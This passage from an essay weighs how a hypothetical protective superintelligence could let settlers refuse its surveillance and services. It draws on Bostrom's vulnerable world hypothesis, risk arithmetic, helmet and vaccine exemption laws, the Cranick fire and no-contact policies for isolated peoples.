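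Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world isn't vulnerable. He doesn't conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon, and he warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people dull and cautious because everything they did was on record. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anybody to try an alternative. Even a system kept switched off would be a risk, because someone could switch it on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it runs, but leaves open how well this would work.

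His argument supports a narrower power than his Panopticon might suggest, namely the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as releasing a plague. It gives a guardian no reason to use the same cameras to enforce rules about drugs or sex.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable. People often claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but he had yet to see a data series showing that trend for any of the three. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", since a policy designed around a very unlikely disaster may work badly the rest of the time. A sudden discovery like easy nuclear weapons need not show up in earlier data, so the absence of a trend would be poor evidence against one. It is a better objection to anyone who claims to know how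 likely such a discovery is. Surveillance might also create some of the danger it is supposed to prevent, if it drove resentful people towards violence.

### How small risks add up

Suppose *N* people refuse the guardian, and each independently has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year. Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards formula then applies, with a card for every person in every year, so the probability of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

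1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*NT*</sup>.

The table gives the results for fifty years. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p*.

| People who refuse | *p* = one in a million | *p* = one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 39% |

With 10,000 refusers and a yearly chance of one in a million each, the risk is about 39%. If the yearly chance is a hundred times smaller, the risk falls to about 0.5%. Most people would call the first risk intolerable, and many might accept the second for the sake of 10,000 people's freedom. Nobody could tell from the refusers' behaviour which figure was right, because in either case they would do nothing alarming in a typical year. A guardian that wanted to refuse every request could assume the higher yearly chance.

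The formula also leaves out several factors. The danger may grow as technology improves. Settlers would be less dangerous than the same number of hermits if they watched one another, and more dangerous if they conspired. People planning a massacre have a special reason to ask for an exemption, so the average applicant may be more dangerous than the average person, even if nearly all applicants are harmless.

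If the guardian would accept a 1% risk over fifty years, and *p* is one in a million, it could exempt about 200 of the settlement's 5,000 people. Nozick described a version of this problem, in which each of many independents might be safe enough alone but all of them together were not. He thought no agency would be entitled to choose which of them could continue, because its clients had no such right to give it. The independents might distribute a limited number of permits by lottery, but each would do better by staying out of the scheme and letting the others restrain themselves. A guardian could hold the lottery anyway, but on Nozick's premises it would have no right to.

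Shortening the exemption reduces the risk in the same way as having fewer refusers does. For 10,000 refusers at the higher value of *p*, the risk over five years is about 5%. The guardian could grant a short exemption and review it as it learned more, but it would learn very little about a one-in-a-million danger from five years without an incident.

### Refusing protection and keeping dangerous tools

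In the formula, *p* depends on both whether a person would cause a catastrophe and whether she could. Refusing the guardian's protection changes neither directly. A woman who lives without its doctors or police, and owns nothing more dangerous than a tractor, has a *p* of practically zero, even if she hates the guardian. Someone who is content under the guardian's protection but has a machine for making viruses may be far more dangerous. The guardian therefore has much more reason to worry about who has such machines than about who has opted out.

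The guardian could try to reduce *p* by screening people for bad intentions. Bostrom thinks this would achieve little on a world scale. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because in many scenarios the remaining half could still cause the catastrophe. Screening would help a small settlement more, since halving *p* for 10,000 refusers lowers the risk from 39% to 22%. But it also catches innocent people. Bostrom imagines that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a note, he mentions a milder policy of keeping people under weak suspicion away from the equipment but leaving them free. If the guardian kept the equipment from everyone, it wouldn't need to decide who was a suspect.

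Bostrom's example of a limit on capability is DNA synthesis. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. The settlers could order the DNA they needed, and the company would check each order for dangerous sequences. The settlers would still be monitored, but only through their orders. Drexler's limited assemblers would make even that monitoring unnecessary, because they couldn't make a virus.

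Limits on capability can't replace monitoring when the dangerous thing is easy to make from ordinary materials. A modern settlement needs glass, metal and batteries, so if those were enough to make a nuclear bomb, a guardian would have to watch what people did with them. The settlers might also build an unrestricted machine of their own. How closely the guardian must watch for this depends on how long the work takes and how visible it is. Inspections every six months would catch a project before it was finished if it took at least a year and left traces an inspector couldn't miss, but periodic visits would be useless if the work took only an afternoon with household equipment.

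Capability limits can replace most monitoring for technologies that need rare parts, large buildings or a long time to make. For other technologies, the guardian has to choose between the settlers' privacy and other people's safety, unless it can find a defence that makes the weapon harmless, such as a vaccine that works against every engineered virus.

### What the settlers could build

The settlers' third request was that the guardian not ban anything they build. The guardian could grant nearly all of this. Looms and printing presses endanger nobody outside the settlement. A home-made aircraft might kill its pilot, but stopping her for that reason would be paternalism. If she might crash it into a neighbouring town, the guardian could let her fly as long as she had insurance to cover the damage, which is one of the arrangements Nozick considered for risky activities. Insurance would not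 work for a self-copying machine or an engineered plague, because a release might leave no survivors to compensate.

So the guardian has a good case for forbidding the settlers to build a short list of things that could each kill on an enormous scale. That case doesn't extend to everything that might conceivably be misused, since almost any tool would qualify. The guardian should also have to show how an item on the list could do that much harm, because the settlers can examine a claim about a virus much more easily than a guess about the value of *p*. In some cases the full explanation would teach people how to make the weapon, so the guardian might have to show it only to a few experts whom the settlers had chosen and who agreed to keep it secret.

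Nozick's principle would entitle the settlers to compensation for the ban on private virus laboratories. The ban applies to everyone, but other people have the guardian's hospitals, while the settlers had planned to make their own medicines and could be left with none. If the hospitals would treat them without conditions, the guardian could fairly expect them to go there, since Nozick expects people to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. But if the guardian treats only people who accept a sensor in every kitchen, the ban has taken away the settlers' way of avoiding the sensors. If the ban stops them from making insulin, the guardian owes them insulin, and it should leave the supplies at the edge of the settlement without asking to come in.

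## What voluntary and compulsory safety institutions show

Nobody has lived under a protective superintelligence, but governments have often had to decide what to do about people who refuse protection. How well a refusal works out depends a great deal on who it can harm. A motorcyclist without a helmet mostly endangers himself, whereas a child without a measles vaccine can infect a baby in a waiting room. Rescue services have a different problem, because someone who turned them down may later call for help.

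### Motorcycle helmets

In 1967 the US government began using highway money to get states to pass helmet laws. By 1975, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*, 48 of the 50 states had laws covering every rider. Congress then took away the government's power to withhold the money, and many states repealed or narrowed their laws. The number of states with these laws in 1975 was therefore poor evidence of what the states wanted. The settlers' acceptance of sensors would be poor evidence of what they wanted, too, if they had accepted them to keep a hospital.

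In April 2012, Michigan narrowed its helmet law to let riders aged 21 or over go without a helmet if they had a motorcycle licence and an extra $20,000 of insurance. *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after, using police records of 7,235 riders in crashes and hospital records of 1,094 riders treated at trauma centres.

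| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Riders in crashes who wore a helmet | 93.7% | 71.1% |
| Riders in crashes who died | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Trauma patients with a head injury | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Trauma patients who needed neurosurgical procedures | 3.7% | 6.5% |

Serious head injuries became more common, but the number of deaths hardly changed, going from 117 to 116. This is weaker evidence for the repeal than it seems. Carter and colleagues cite a review which found that helmets reduce deaths in crashes by 42%. If that is right, the fall in helmet use should have raised the number of deaths to about 137, but an increase of 20 is small enough that chance could have offset it in a single year. Among riders who still wore helmets, the share who died fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, perhaps because the more reckless riders had stopped wearing them.

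Figures for longer periods look worse for repeal. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Since Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal, Deaths Up, Injuries Down* uses state police data to argue that the worst fears of repeal's opponents had not come true, but deaths in the same data were 23% higher. Pennsylvania repealed its law in 2003, and *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* reports 134 deaths in 2002 and 205 in 2005. Neither comparison accounts for changes in how many people ride.

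Michigan's insurance rule was meant to make riders who refuse helmets pay for their own injuries. At one trauma centre in the state, acute care for a rider without a helmet cost about $33,000, which was 35%, or roughly $8,500, more than for a rider with one. The required $20,000 of cover is therefore enough for the average extra cost. It would pay for only a small part of a lifetime of care after a severe brain injury, and somebody else would have to pay the rest.

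Helmet use also fell among people the exemption was not meant for. Riders aged 16 to 20 still had to wear helmets, but use among those who crashed fell from 89% to 73%, possibly because police can't tell a rider's age from a distance. Use fell most among drunk riders, from 84% to 45%. Someone who decides while drunk to ride without a helmet has not made the considered choice that defenders of the repeal had in mind. A guardian could do better by checking riders' ages and asking for their decisions in advance, when they are sober.

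Even so, about 70% of the riders who crashed were still wearing helmets. IIHS's *Head injuries rise as riders ditch helmets in Michigan* puts helmet use among all riders at about 75%, compared with about 65% in Texas and Kentucky after similar repeals. People who can refuse a protection often keep it. Since those who refuse mainly endanger themselves, the state never had to limit how many could do so.

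### Compulsory vaccination and the conscience clause

Vaccination is harder to leave to individuals. England's Vaccination Act of 1853 required parents to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox within about three months of birth or face a fine. An Act of 1867 let the authorities prosecute the same parents repeatedly. Prosperous objectors could pay the fines and keep refusing, but poor ones might lose their furniture or go to prison.

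After decades of protest, Parliament added a conscience clause in 1898. A parent could get an exemption by convincing magistrates that he sincerely believed vaccination would harm his child. Some magistrates were very hard to convince, and from 1907 a parent only had to make a formal declaration. A guardian could probably judge sincerity much better than a Victorian magistrate, but it might have to examine the beliefs and private conversations that the settlers want to keep from it. Accepting a signed declaration exempts some insincere refusers, but it spares everyone that examination.

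The leading American case is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge ordered its residents to get vaccinated, and a pastor called Henning Jacobson refused. The Supreme Court upheld his $5 fine (a little under $200 today) by seven votes to two, reasoning that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. It also suggested that the rule should not apply to an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. Nobody vaccinated Jacobson by force, and the Court did not decide whether anybody could have. The case is therefore a precedent for penalizing refusal, but a guardian would need another argument for making refusal impossible.

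American states now enforce vaccination mainly through schools. PBS's *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* explains that every state requires vaccines for children in schools and childcare, with exemptions for medical reasons. Most states also exempt families with religious or personal objections. A family that refuses without an exemption loses its child's place, which resembles the guardian's proposal to close its hospital to settlers who refuse sensors. But an unvaccinated child can spread measles at school, whereas a sensor in a settler's kitchen does nothing to make the hospital safer for other patients.

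How easily people can get an exemption seems to matter a good deal. Saad Omer and colleagues compared American states in a 2006 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The share of children with a non-medical exemption rose from about 1% in 1991 to 2.5% in 2004 in states that allowed exemptions for personal beliefs, but stayed at about 1% in states that allowed only religious ones. After adjusting for demographic differences, the researchers found about 50% more whooping cough in states that granted exemptions easily than in states that made them hard to get.

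States differ in other ways that could affect whooping cough, so the procedure may not explain all of the difference. But the explanation is plausible, because some parents with no strong objection to vaccines will sign a form if that takes less time than a doctor's appointment. A procedure that takes an afternoon discourages these parents without requiring an official to judge anyone's reasons. It also discourages convinced objectors who can't get an afternoon off work, so a guardian using this method would have to make the effort about equal for everyone.

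### How many people can refuse the measles vaccine

The number of refusals that a population can absorb depends on the disease's *reproduction number*, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Epidemiologists often use 15 for measles. Suppose that a fraction *i* of the population is immune and that people mix at random. A case will then infect 15 × (1 − *i*) others on average, because the rest of the people it would have infected are immune. An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case, so

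15 × (1 − *i*) < 1, which means *i* > 1 − 1/15, or about 93.3%.

Making 93.3% of people immune to measles requires vaccinating more than 93.3%, because the vaccine doesn't always work. Two doses are about 97% effective, according to *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026), so about 96.2% of people (0.933 ÷ 0.97) need the vaccine. Just under 4% can therefore go unvaccinated, or 190 people in a population of 5,000.

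Objectors can't use all of this allowance, because some people can't have the vaccine. Babies are too young for the routine doses, and some cancer patients have immune systems too weak for a live vaccine. The allowance also depends on the reproduction number, which varies from place to place. About 94.5% of people need to be vaccinated if it is 12, and about 97.4% if it is 18, the highest figure in Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026). Health agencies' 95% target is towards the lower end of this range.

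The assumption of random mixing matters even more for opt-outs. Suppose 5,000 refusers live in a region of 140,000 people where everyone else has had both doses. They make up about 3.6% of the population, which is within the allowance. If they are scattered, someone with measles will rarely meet enough of them to start an outbreak. But if they all live in one settlement, a single infected visitor could start an outbreak that reaches nearly everyone there, even though the region's vaccine coverage is the same.

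This is why the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) asks for 95% coverage in every community "without exception". According to Gulf News' *Measles is no longer considered 'eliminated' in the US and Mexico*, the recent North American outbreaks started in close-knit Mennonite communities and then spread to other places with low vaccination rates. Letting a limited number of people refuse the measles vaccine works only if they live apart from one another, but the settlers want to live together. A guardian that let all 5,000 of them refuse should expect an outbreak. It could protect most people outside the group by offering them the vaccine, but not babies too young to receive it.

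### Exemptions and outbreaks in the United States, 2025–2026

Vaccine exemptions are rising in the United States, leaving less room for people to opt out safely. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026), 4.2% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine in the 2025–26 school year, up from 3.6% the year before. The rate was over 5% in 24 states. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) attributes the whole increase since 2019–20 to religious and personal exemptions, because medical ones have not risen. Over the same period, measles vaccine coverage fell from 95.2% to 92.4%. If a whole population had that coverage and mixed at random, each measles case would cause about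 1.6 more.

Refusal explains only part of the shortfall. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of both measles doses, but only about 155,000 had an exemption, so at least 125,000 had neither a complete record nor an exemption. Some of their parents may have refused without claiming an exemption, but others had probably missed an appointment or lost the paperwork. A state could reach those families by running a clinic at school, without overriding anyone's objection.

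States have responded to outbreaks in opposite ways. California in 2015 and New York in 2019 ended non-medical vaccine exemptions for schoolchildren after measles outbreaks. Texas passed a law that made exemptions easier to get. It had more than half of the country's measles cases when Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record* appeared.

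On 17 November 2026, PAHO withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. A country loses this status when one strain of the virus circulates for at least 12 months. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* gives 5,412 confirmed US cases in 2026 up to 12 November, and ten deaths reported by the states. The US had 2,289 cases in all of 2025. Mexico and Bolivia lost their status on the same day, and Canada had lost its own a year earlier.

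Of the first 1,487 American measles cases in 2026, 92% were in people who were unvaccinated or whose status was unknown, and only 4% were in people with both doses, according to CIDRAP's *US measles outbreak approaches 1,500 cases* (2026). These figures don't show that refusers mainly hurt themselves, because about a fifth of the cases were in children under five, who were too young to decide for themselves. Some of the unvaccinated adults may never have refused either, since PAHO blames the resurgence on poor access to health services as well as on hesitancy.

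### The Cranick fire

Rural residents around South Fulton, Tennessee, have no county fire department. In 2010 the city's firefighters protected them for $75 a year and did not put out fires at homes whose owners hadn't paid. On 29 September, Gene Cranick's grandson was burning rubbish near the family home when the fire got out of control. MSNBC (2010) reported that emergency operators told Cranick he was not on their list.

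Firefighters came to the Cranicks' house fire only when it threatened a neighbour who had paid the annual fee, which the Cranicks had not. According to APCO International's *Fire Response Not Povided Because Family Did Not Pay Annual Fee* (2010), the neighbour begged the crew to save the Cranicks' house and her husband offered to pay. The firefighters protected the neighbours' property and let the house burn with three dogs and a cat inside. One firefighter called it sickening, and the city manager, Jeff Vowell, said his heart went out to the family.

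The city required payment in advance because a fire engine costs the same whether or not any houses burn down that year. If people could pay the $75 after a fire had started, hardly anyone would pay before, and the city could not keep an engine ready on the fees of the few people whose houses caught fire. But Cranick had paid in earlier years, and he told Blackburn (2010), in *Tennessee Family's Home Burns to the Ground as Firefighters Stand and Watch*, that he had just forgotten this time. He had not bet that he wouldn't need the service. South Fulton's default was not to cover people who hadn't paid, so it treated his missed payment as a refusal, and he lost his home.

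A second house burned in the same way in December 2011. In March 2012, city commissioners voted three to two to answer every call within five miles and bill non-subscribers $3,500. Vowell, by then a commissioner, voted for the change and called the charge "still punitive enough", as WKMS reported in *South Fulton Adopts New Fire Subscription Service* (2012).

The mayor, David Crocker, voted against the new ordinance. He predicted that fewer people would subscribe once they knew the firefighters would come anyway (Menees, 2012, *Fire response policy in South Fulton sparks new ordinance*). He also thought that people who struggled to find $75 would never find $3,500, and that the city would end up owning bits of land out in the county.

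The arithmetic supports Crocker. Under the new rules a subscriber paid $75 a year plus $750 for each call, so subscribing saved $2,750 if there was a fire. On average, that was worth the money only for a household that expected a fire at least once every 37 years. American fire departments attend roughly 350,000 home fires a year among about 140 million homes, or one fire per home every 400 years. At that rate, the extra charge for non-subscribers would have to be about $30,000 before the subscription paid for itself. The City of South Fulton's *Resolution No. 2024-02* (2024) raised the subscription to $100 and the charge to $5,000 per response, which is still far too low to make subscribing worth the money for the average household.

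But the city was still selling subscriptions in 2024. Some people will pay $100 to avoid any chance of a $5,000 bill, and others may subscribe because they think it is the decent thing to do. Voluntary payments don't always raise enough money, though. Across the state line in Fulton County, Kentucky, the ambulance service relied on optional memberships and nearly became insolvent because too few people joined. The Current's *Fiscal Court passes tax plan to fund ambulance service* reports that county officials voted three to two, on a first reading, for a property tax that would make everyone contribute.

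### Evacuation orders and the rescue dilemma

Some people refuse protection deliberately. In 1980 Harry Truman, an 83-year-old innkeeper, refused to leave his lodge beside Mount St Helens despite weeks of warnings, and died there when the volcano erupted. He knew about the danger and had told reporters he would not go. His refusal was clearly genuine, and it put few other people at risk.

Hurricanes are a more mixed case, because some people choose to stay and others have no way to leave. Tens of thousands of people were still in New Orleans when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Many had no car, and others would not leave their pets. The Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people in the region. In 2006 Congress required emergency plans to provide for people with pets, which removed one reason for refusing to leave without punishing anyone.

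People who stay behind can also endanger the crews who come for them. A 2009 Texas law can make people who knowingly ignore a mandatory evacuation order pay for their rescue. Before Hurricane Harvey in 2017, an official in Rockport, Texas, told residents who were staying to write their names and Social Security numbers on their arms so that others could identify their bodies. This was a warning rather than a threat, because rescuers cannot go out at the height of a hurricane.

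All these services face the same dilemma. If they rescue everyone, refusing carries little risk, and people who prepared or paid in advance end up subsidizing those who didn't. If they don't rescue people who refused, anyone who was careless or changed their mind too late is left without help. Rescuing people and billing them afterwards is a compromise, but it works only if the bill is large enough to discourage people from refusing carelessly and they can still afford to pay it.

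The dilemma would be milder for a guardian in one respect. South Fulton needed subscriptions to pay for its fire engines, but a guardian that ran most of the world's factories would not need $100 from each settler. Settlers who relied on its rescue without contributing would take very little from anyone. Billing them for a rescue might do more harm than letting them ride free, since a settlement deep in debt to the guardian would find it hard to refuse its later requests.

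The guardian would also have less excuse than human rescuers for staying away. A fire chief may have only one engine, and a coastguard may face winds that are too strong, but a guardian with robots that could fly through a hurricane would be leaving people to die because of something they had signed. It should therefore still rescue people who have refused its services, unless they have separately and clearly refused rescue too. Hospitals already accept refusals this specific from Jehovah's Witnesses, many of whom carry cards declining blood transfusions even to save their lives. Under this rule the guardian would have saved Cranick's house but left Truman on his mountain, because only Truman had clearly refused rescue.

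### What a guardian could copy

A guardian could copy several of these arrangements directly. It could make refusers insure against the costs they impose on others, as Michigan did, or ask them to make a declaration, as England did after 1907. It could also look for people who haven't actually refused, such as parents who lost a form. These measures require some attention to why people refuse, but not great intelligence.

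Copying the rules themselves would be riskier, because human rules are lenient partly by accident. Under Michigan's universal helmet law, about 6% of the riders who crashed were not wearing helmets. Jacobson's penalty for refusing vaccination was a $5 fine. Legislators write laws knowing that the police will miss many offenders and that juries will forgive others. A guardian that enforced the same wording on everybody, every time, would impose a much harsher law than the legislators intended. To keep the law as lenient as it is in practice, the guardian would have to write in exceptions for what human officials overlook.

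People also changed these institutions from outside. English objectors marched and went to prison until Parliament gave way, and South Fulton changed its policy after television coverage of two burning houses embarrassed the city. The firefighters' disgust probably helped, which a guardian's machines would not feel. If the guardian adopted a cruel rule, its subjects might have no election, court or city meeting in which to overturn it. It could also be hard to find out that the rule was bad. Omer compared states with different exemption rules, but researchers would have nothing to compare if a guardian applied one rule to the whole world. The guardian could allow different rules in different places and let outsiders publish the results, but someone other than the guardian would still need the power to act on them.

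The most important limit on the comparison is the number of refusals that each institution can survive.

| What people refuse | Who bears most of the cost | How many can refuse before others are in serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle helmet | The rider, and whoever pays for his care | Any number |
| Fire cover | The homeowner, and neighbours if the fire spreads | Any number, if firefighters still protect the neighbours |
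| The measles vaccine | Other people without immunity, including babies | Just under 4%, if they are scattered |
| A ban on making a germ that could kill billions | Possibly everyone | Perhaps none |

A government can also recover after misjudging how many people can safely refuse measles vaccination. Canada declared its outbreak over in October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), and can regain its elimination status after 12 months without transmission. Bolivia's health minister reported an 83% fall in cases during 2026, which she credited partly to vaccination. People had already died, but these recoveries were possible because no single refuser could do unlimited damage. A guardian could manage many shared risks the same way, by letting people refuse, watching the results and tightening the rules if too many did.

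That method doesn't work against a danger that one refuser can bring about alone, because the first bad result may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Smallpox has been a danger of both kinds. In 1898 an English father could refuse the vaccine for his child, and the country could absorb many such refusals. Since the world eradicated the disease, the World Health Organization has authorised only two laboratories to keep the virus, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia, and nobody has proposed letting individuals keep it on grounds of conscience.

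## Guarding people from outside while leaving them alone

A guardian could protect the settlement without entering it, by keeping dangerous people and things out. Several governments try to do this for Indigenous peoples who avoid contact with outsiders. A state with aircraft and police forbids its own citizens to enter the territory of people with bows and arrows, and in principle leaves everyone inside alone. This is the closest real case, though the difference in power is much smaller than between a guardian and the settlers.

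### How a no-contact policy works

For decades Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples, often to clear land for roads and other projects. In June 1987 Sydney Possuelo, one of its frontiersmen, gathered the agency's contact specialists to review the results. According to the Pulitzer Center, they agreed that contact was inherently damaging and that FUNAI should attempt it only if a group faced extinction. Instituto Socioambiental describes the exception more loosely, as covering groups "at risk". Otherwise, FUNAI would map the groups' territories, get the land legally recognized, and keep out loggers, miners and settlers.

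To do this, FUNAI has to find people without meeting them. Its staff look for footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens and hunting traps. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) reports that Brazil fully recognised one territory, Massaco, in 1998, before any outsider had seen the people who lived there. A temporary order can close an area as soon as there is evidence that people may live there, but full recognition is slow and took 41 years in one case. In 2005 a judge lobbied by loggers and local politicians overturned the temporary order protecting the Kawahiva, a group of perhaps a few dozen people, though the authorities later restored it.

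India guards North Sentinel Island, which is about the size of Manhattan, under a 1956 regulation that bans unauthorised entry to tribal reserves in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands. The exclusion zone runs five kilometres out to sea, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe*. Indian officials visited with gifts from the 1960s to the 1990s but now follow a rule of "eyes on, hands off". In November 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary. He had got past the patrols with the help of fishermen, who received 25,000 rupees, according to Mongabay-India's *Sentinelese in shadows a lesson in letting live* (2018).

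Both countries' rules restrain outsiders. As Possuelo said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sealing Off Lost Tribes Of Amazon*, "Our job is to keep modern society away from them." The people inside don't have to obey or sign anything, or even know that the boundary exists.

The UN human rights office's *Directrices de Protección para los Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento* (OHCHR, 2012), based on consultations in seven South American countries, treats respect for a people's decision to stay isolated as part of its right to self-determination. Under these guidelines, states should keep outsiders and their businesses off the land and restrict access to buffer zones around it. International law also requires the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples to activities on their land. Survival International concludes that all such activities are forbidden on the land of isolated peoples,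 because nobody can get consent from people who refuse to meet anyone. Their silence therefore counts as refusal, unlike under Austria's organ-donor rule, which presumes consent.

### Reading a refusal from behaviour

Outsiders have to infer what isolated peoples want from how they behave. Some leave crossed spears or snares on paths, and others run away or shoot. The evidence from North Sentinel is more mixed than the islanders' reputation suggests. The islanders sometimes accepted coconuts. In 1974, an official party left a doll and a pig on the beach, and the islanders speared both, buried the pig and shot a film-maker in the thigh. T. N. Pandit, an anthropologist who first visited in 1967, told Survival International that some of the men would turn their backs on the visitors and squat on the ground. Another anthropologist, Justin, who went to the islands more than thirty times, told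 Arab News that he had seen no sign of unfriendliness.

Accepting the coconuts and shooting arrows at the visitors may be consistent, because people can want what visitors bring without wanting the visitors. Similarly, the settlers might want the guardian's medicine without its sensors.

When it is unclear whether a people wants contact, officials have a good reason to assume that it does not. Mistaken contact may bring influenza and cannot be undone, but people who are wrongly left alone can still walk out. In 1984, for example, two brothers from a group of nine Pintupi nomads in the Australian desert met other Pintupi at a campsite, and most of the nine chose to join them. However, people can correct the mistake this way only if they know that there is something outside worth leaving for.

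### How many peoples, and what threatens them

Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. In 2000 it estimated "at least 70", and it attributes the rise mostly to better evidence. It says logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining just over 40%, drug traffickers about a third and missionaries one in six. It warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops what is happening around them.

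Survival International campaigns for no-contact policies, so it has an interest in these figures. The total also counts separate groups in Brazil but whole peoples elsewhere. Brazil's government has used a stricter standard of proof, and at one point it had confirmed only 26 of the 103 cases on its register. Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of an international working group that defends isolated peoples, could not endorse everything in Survival's report, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). It is not in much doubt that loggers and miners are moving in, since critics of no-contact policies also accept this.

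### Walker and Hill's case for contact

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, published in *Science*, the American anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) argued that governments should stop leaving isolated peoples alone and begin "controlled contact". According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone*, they thought that such small populations could not last, for genetic, immunological and political reasons. They argued that drug smugglers, loggers and miners were already getting in and bringing diseases, and that it would be better to send doctors and interpreters first, with food, and have them stay for at least a year.

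Their argument about lives depends on a comparison that we can write down. Suppose a planned contact would kill a fraction *c* of a people, an unplanned one would kill a larger fraction *u*, and the probability of an unplanned contact is *q* if the government holds back. Planned contact then saves lives on average only if

*c* < *q* × *u*.

If a planned contact would kill 10% of the group and an unplanned one 50% (both figures are illustrative), the government should go in when *q*, the chance of unplanned contact if it stays out, is above 20%. Walker and Hill believed that *q* was close to 1 and that good medicine could make *c*, the share killed by planned contact, very small.

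The evidence about *u* is grim, and the two sides don't dispute it. In 1973, 69 Cinta Larga people in Brazil camped across the river from a settlers' town, and 38 of them died of disease. Survival International, citing a 2014 paper that Walker co-wrote, says that three-quarters of the Brazilian Amazon peoples who survived contact lost more than 80% of their population. That paper also found that most of the surviving populations were growing again within a decade, which gives Walker and Hill some support. The Matis, for example, fell to 87 people after contact in the 1970s and now number about 500. But a study of survivors leaves out the peoples who died out, so it makes contact look safer than it was.

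The dispute is mostly about *c*. Possuelo tried to make it zero in 1981, when he led FUNAI's contact with the Arara. He had doctors, nurses, a helicopter and a stock of medicines, but people still died of disease. One expedition from 1981 can't show what a medical team could do today, especially one that stayed for a year. Still, Walker and Hill needed an example of contact going well, and Survival International (2015) replied that the contacts they cited as "quite safe" had left many people dead.

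Other critics concentrated on *q*, which governments can change. Feather (2015), in *Isolated tribes*, accepted that these peoples had little chance without far better protection. But he pointed out that Peru had allowed gas extraction in about a third of the area it had set aside for one of them, the Yora, so "leave them alone" had hardly been tried there. He expected oil companies and loggers to take over any programme of controlled contact, because they want the land. In a letter printed beside Feather's, the anthropologist John Bodley argued that poor enforcement did not make the policy wrong in principle.

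Indigenous organisations objected to the question itself. Ten of them, from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru, wrote in an open letter that the real threats were genocidal violence, invasion, theft and racism. The Peruvian federations AIDESEP and FENAMAD, with others, rejected any attempt to impose a way of life that their "brothers in isolation" had refused. No isolated people had appointed these organisations to speak for it, but some of their members are neighbours or relatives of isolated groups, a connection the anthropologists and Survival International could not claim.

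Survival International forecasts that almost half of these peoples could be gone in ten years, which creates a difficulty for its position. Brazil's exception for groups facing extinction might then apply to more than ninety of them, giving Walker and Hill most of what they wanted. Survival International can avoid this by reading the exception more narrowly, so that it permits contact only when nobody can remove the danger from outside. Expelling loggers is possible, though expensive and sometimes dangerous. Márcio Santilli, a former president of FUNAI, conceded to Scientific American that the policy was only "buying time", but he thought the time gained was central to softening the effects of contact.

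Unlike FUNAI, a guardian could make *q* almost zero, because no logger or missionary would get past it. Walker and Hill's best argument is that contact will come anyway. That wouldn't justify a guardian entering a settlement, because it could easily keep others out.

### What nobody inside agreed to

Walker and Hill also doubted that isolation was a real choice. They predicted that isolated people would want contact once they had "full information" and knew that outsiders were unlikely to massacre or enslave them. Hill, who has worked with such groups for decades, says in ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* that formerly isolated people often told him they had stayed away out of fear. Survival International quotes people who say the opposite. Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, said he would tell any relative he met in the forest to stay there.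 Each side chose whom to quote, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample.

Survival International argues that isolated peoples know what they are refusing, since most own metal tools and many have watched outsiders for years. This is true of bulldozers and guns, but someone watching a logging camp from the trees will learn very little about antibiotics. Fully informing her would require a visit, which she has refused and which might kill her before she could use what she had learned. The first settlers don't have this problem because they have already used the guardian's hospital, but children born inside will know about it only from their parents.

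Nobody asked the Sentinelese whether they wanted the Indian coastguard to enforce a boundary around their island, and the guidelines that forbid any activity without consent make an exception for guarding. This seems defensible as long as the guarding restricts only outsiders. The exclusion zone takes away an Indian fisherman's right to land on the island without taking anything from the islanders. If a guardian secretly put a vaccine in the settlement's water, the settlers would be as unaware of it as the Sentinelese may be of the exclusion zone, but the vaccine would act on the bodies of people who had refused it.

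In practice, guarding people seldom leaves them entirely alone. Officials who fly over a village to check on it are watching people who never agreed to be watched, and states may draw a territory's boundaries too small to cover the area its people use. Two days after the tsunami of December 2004, a coastguard helicopter went to see how the Sentinelese had fared, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The crew learned that the islanders had survived, but the flight was still an intrusion.

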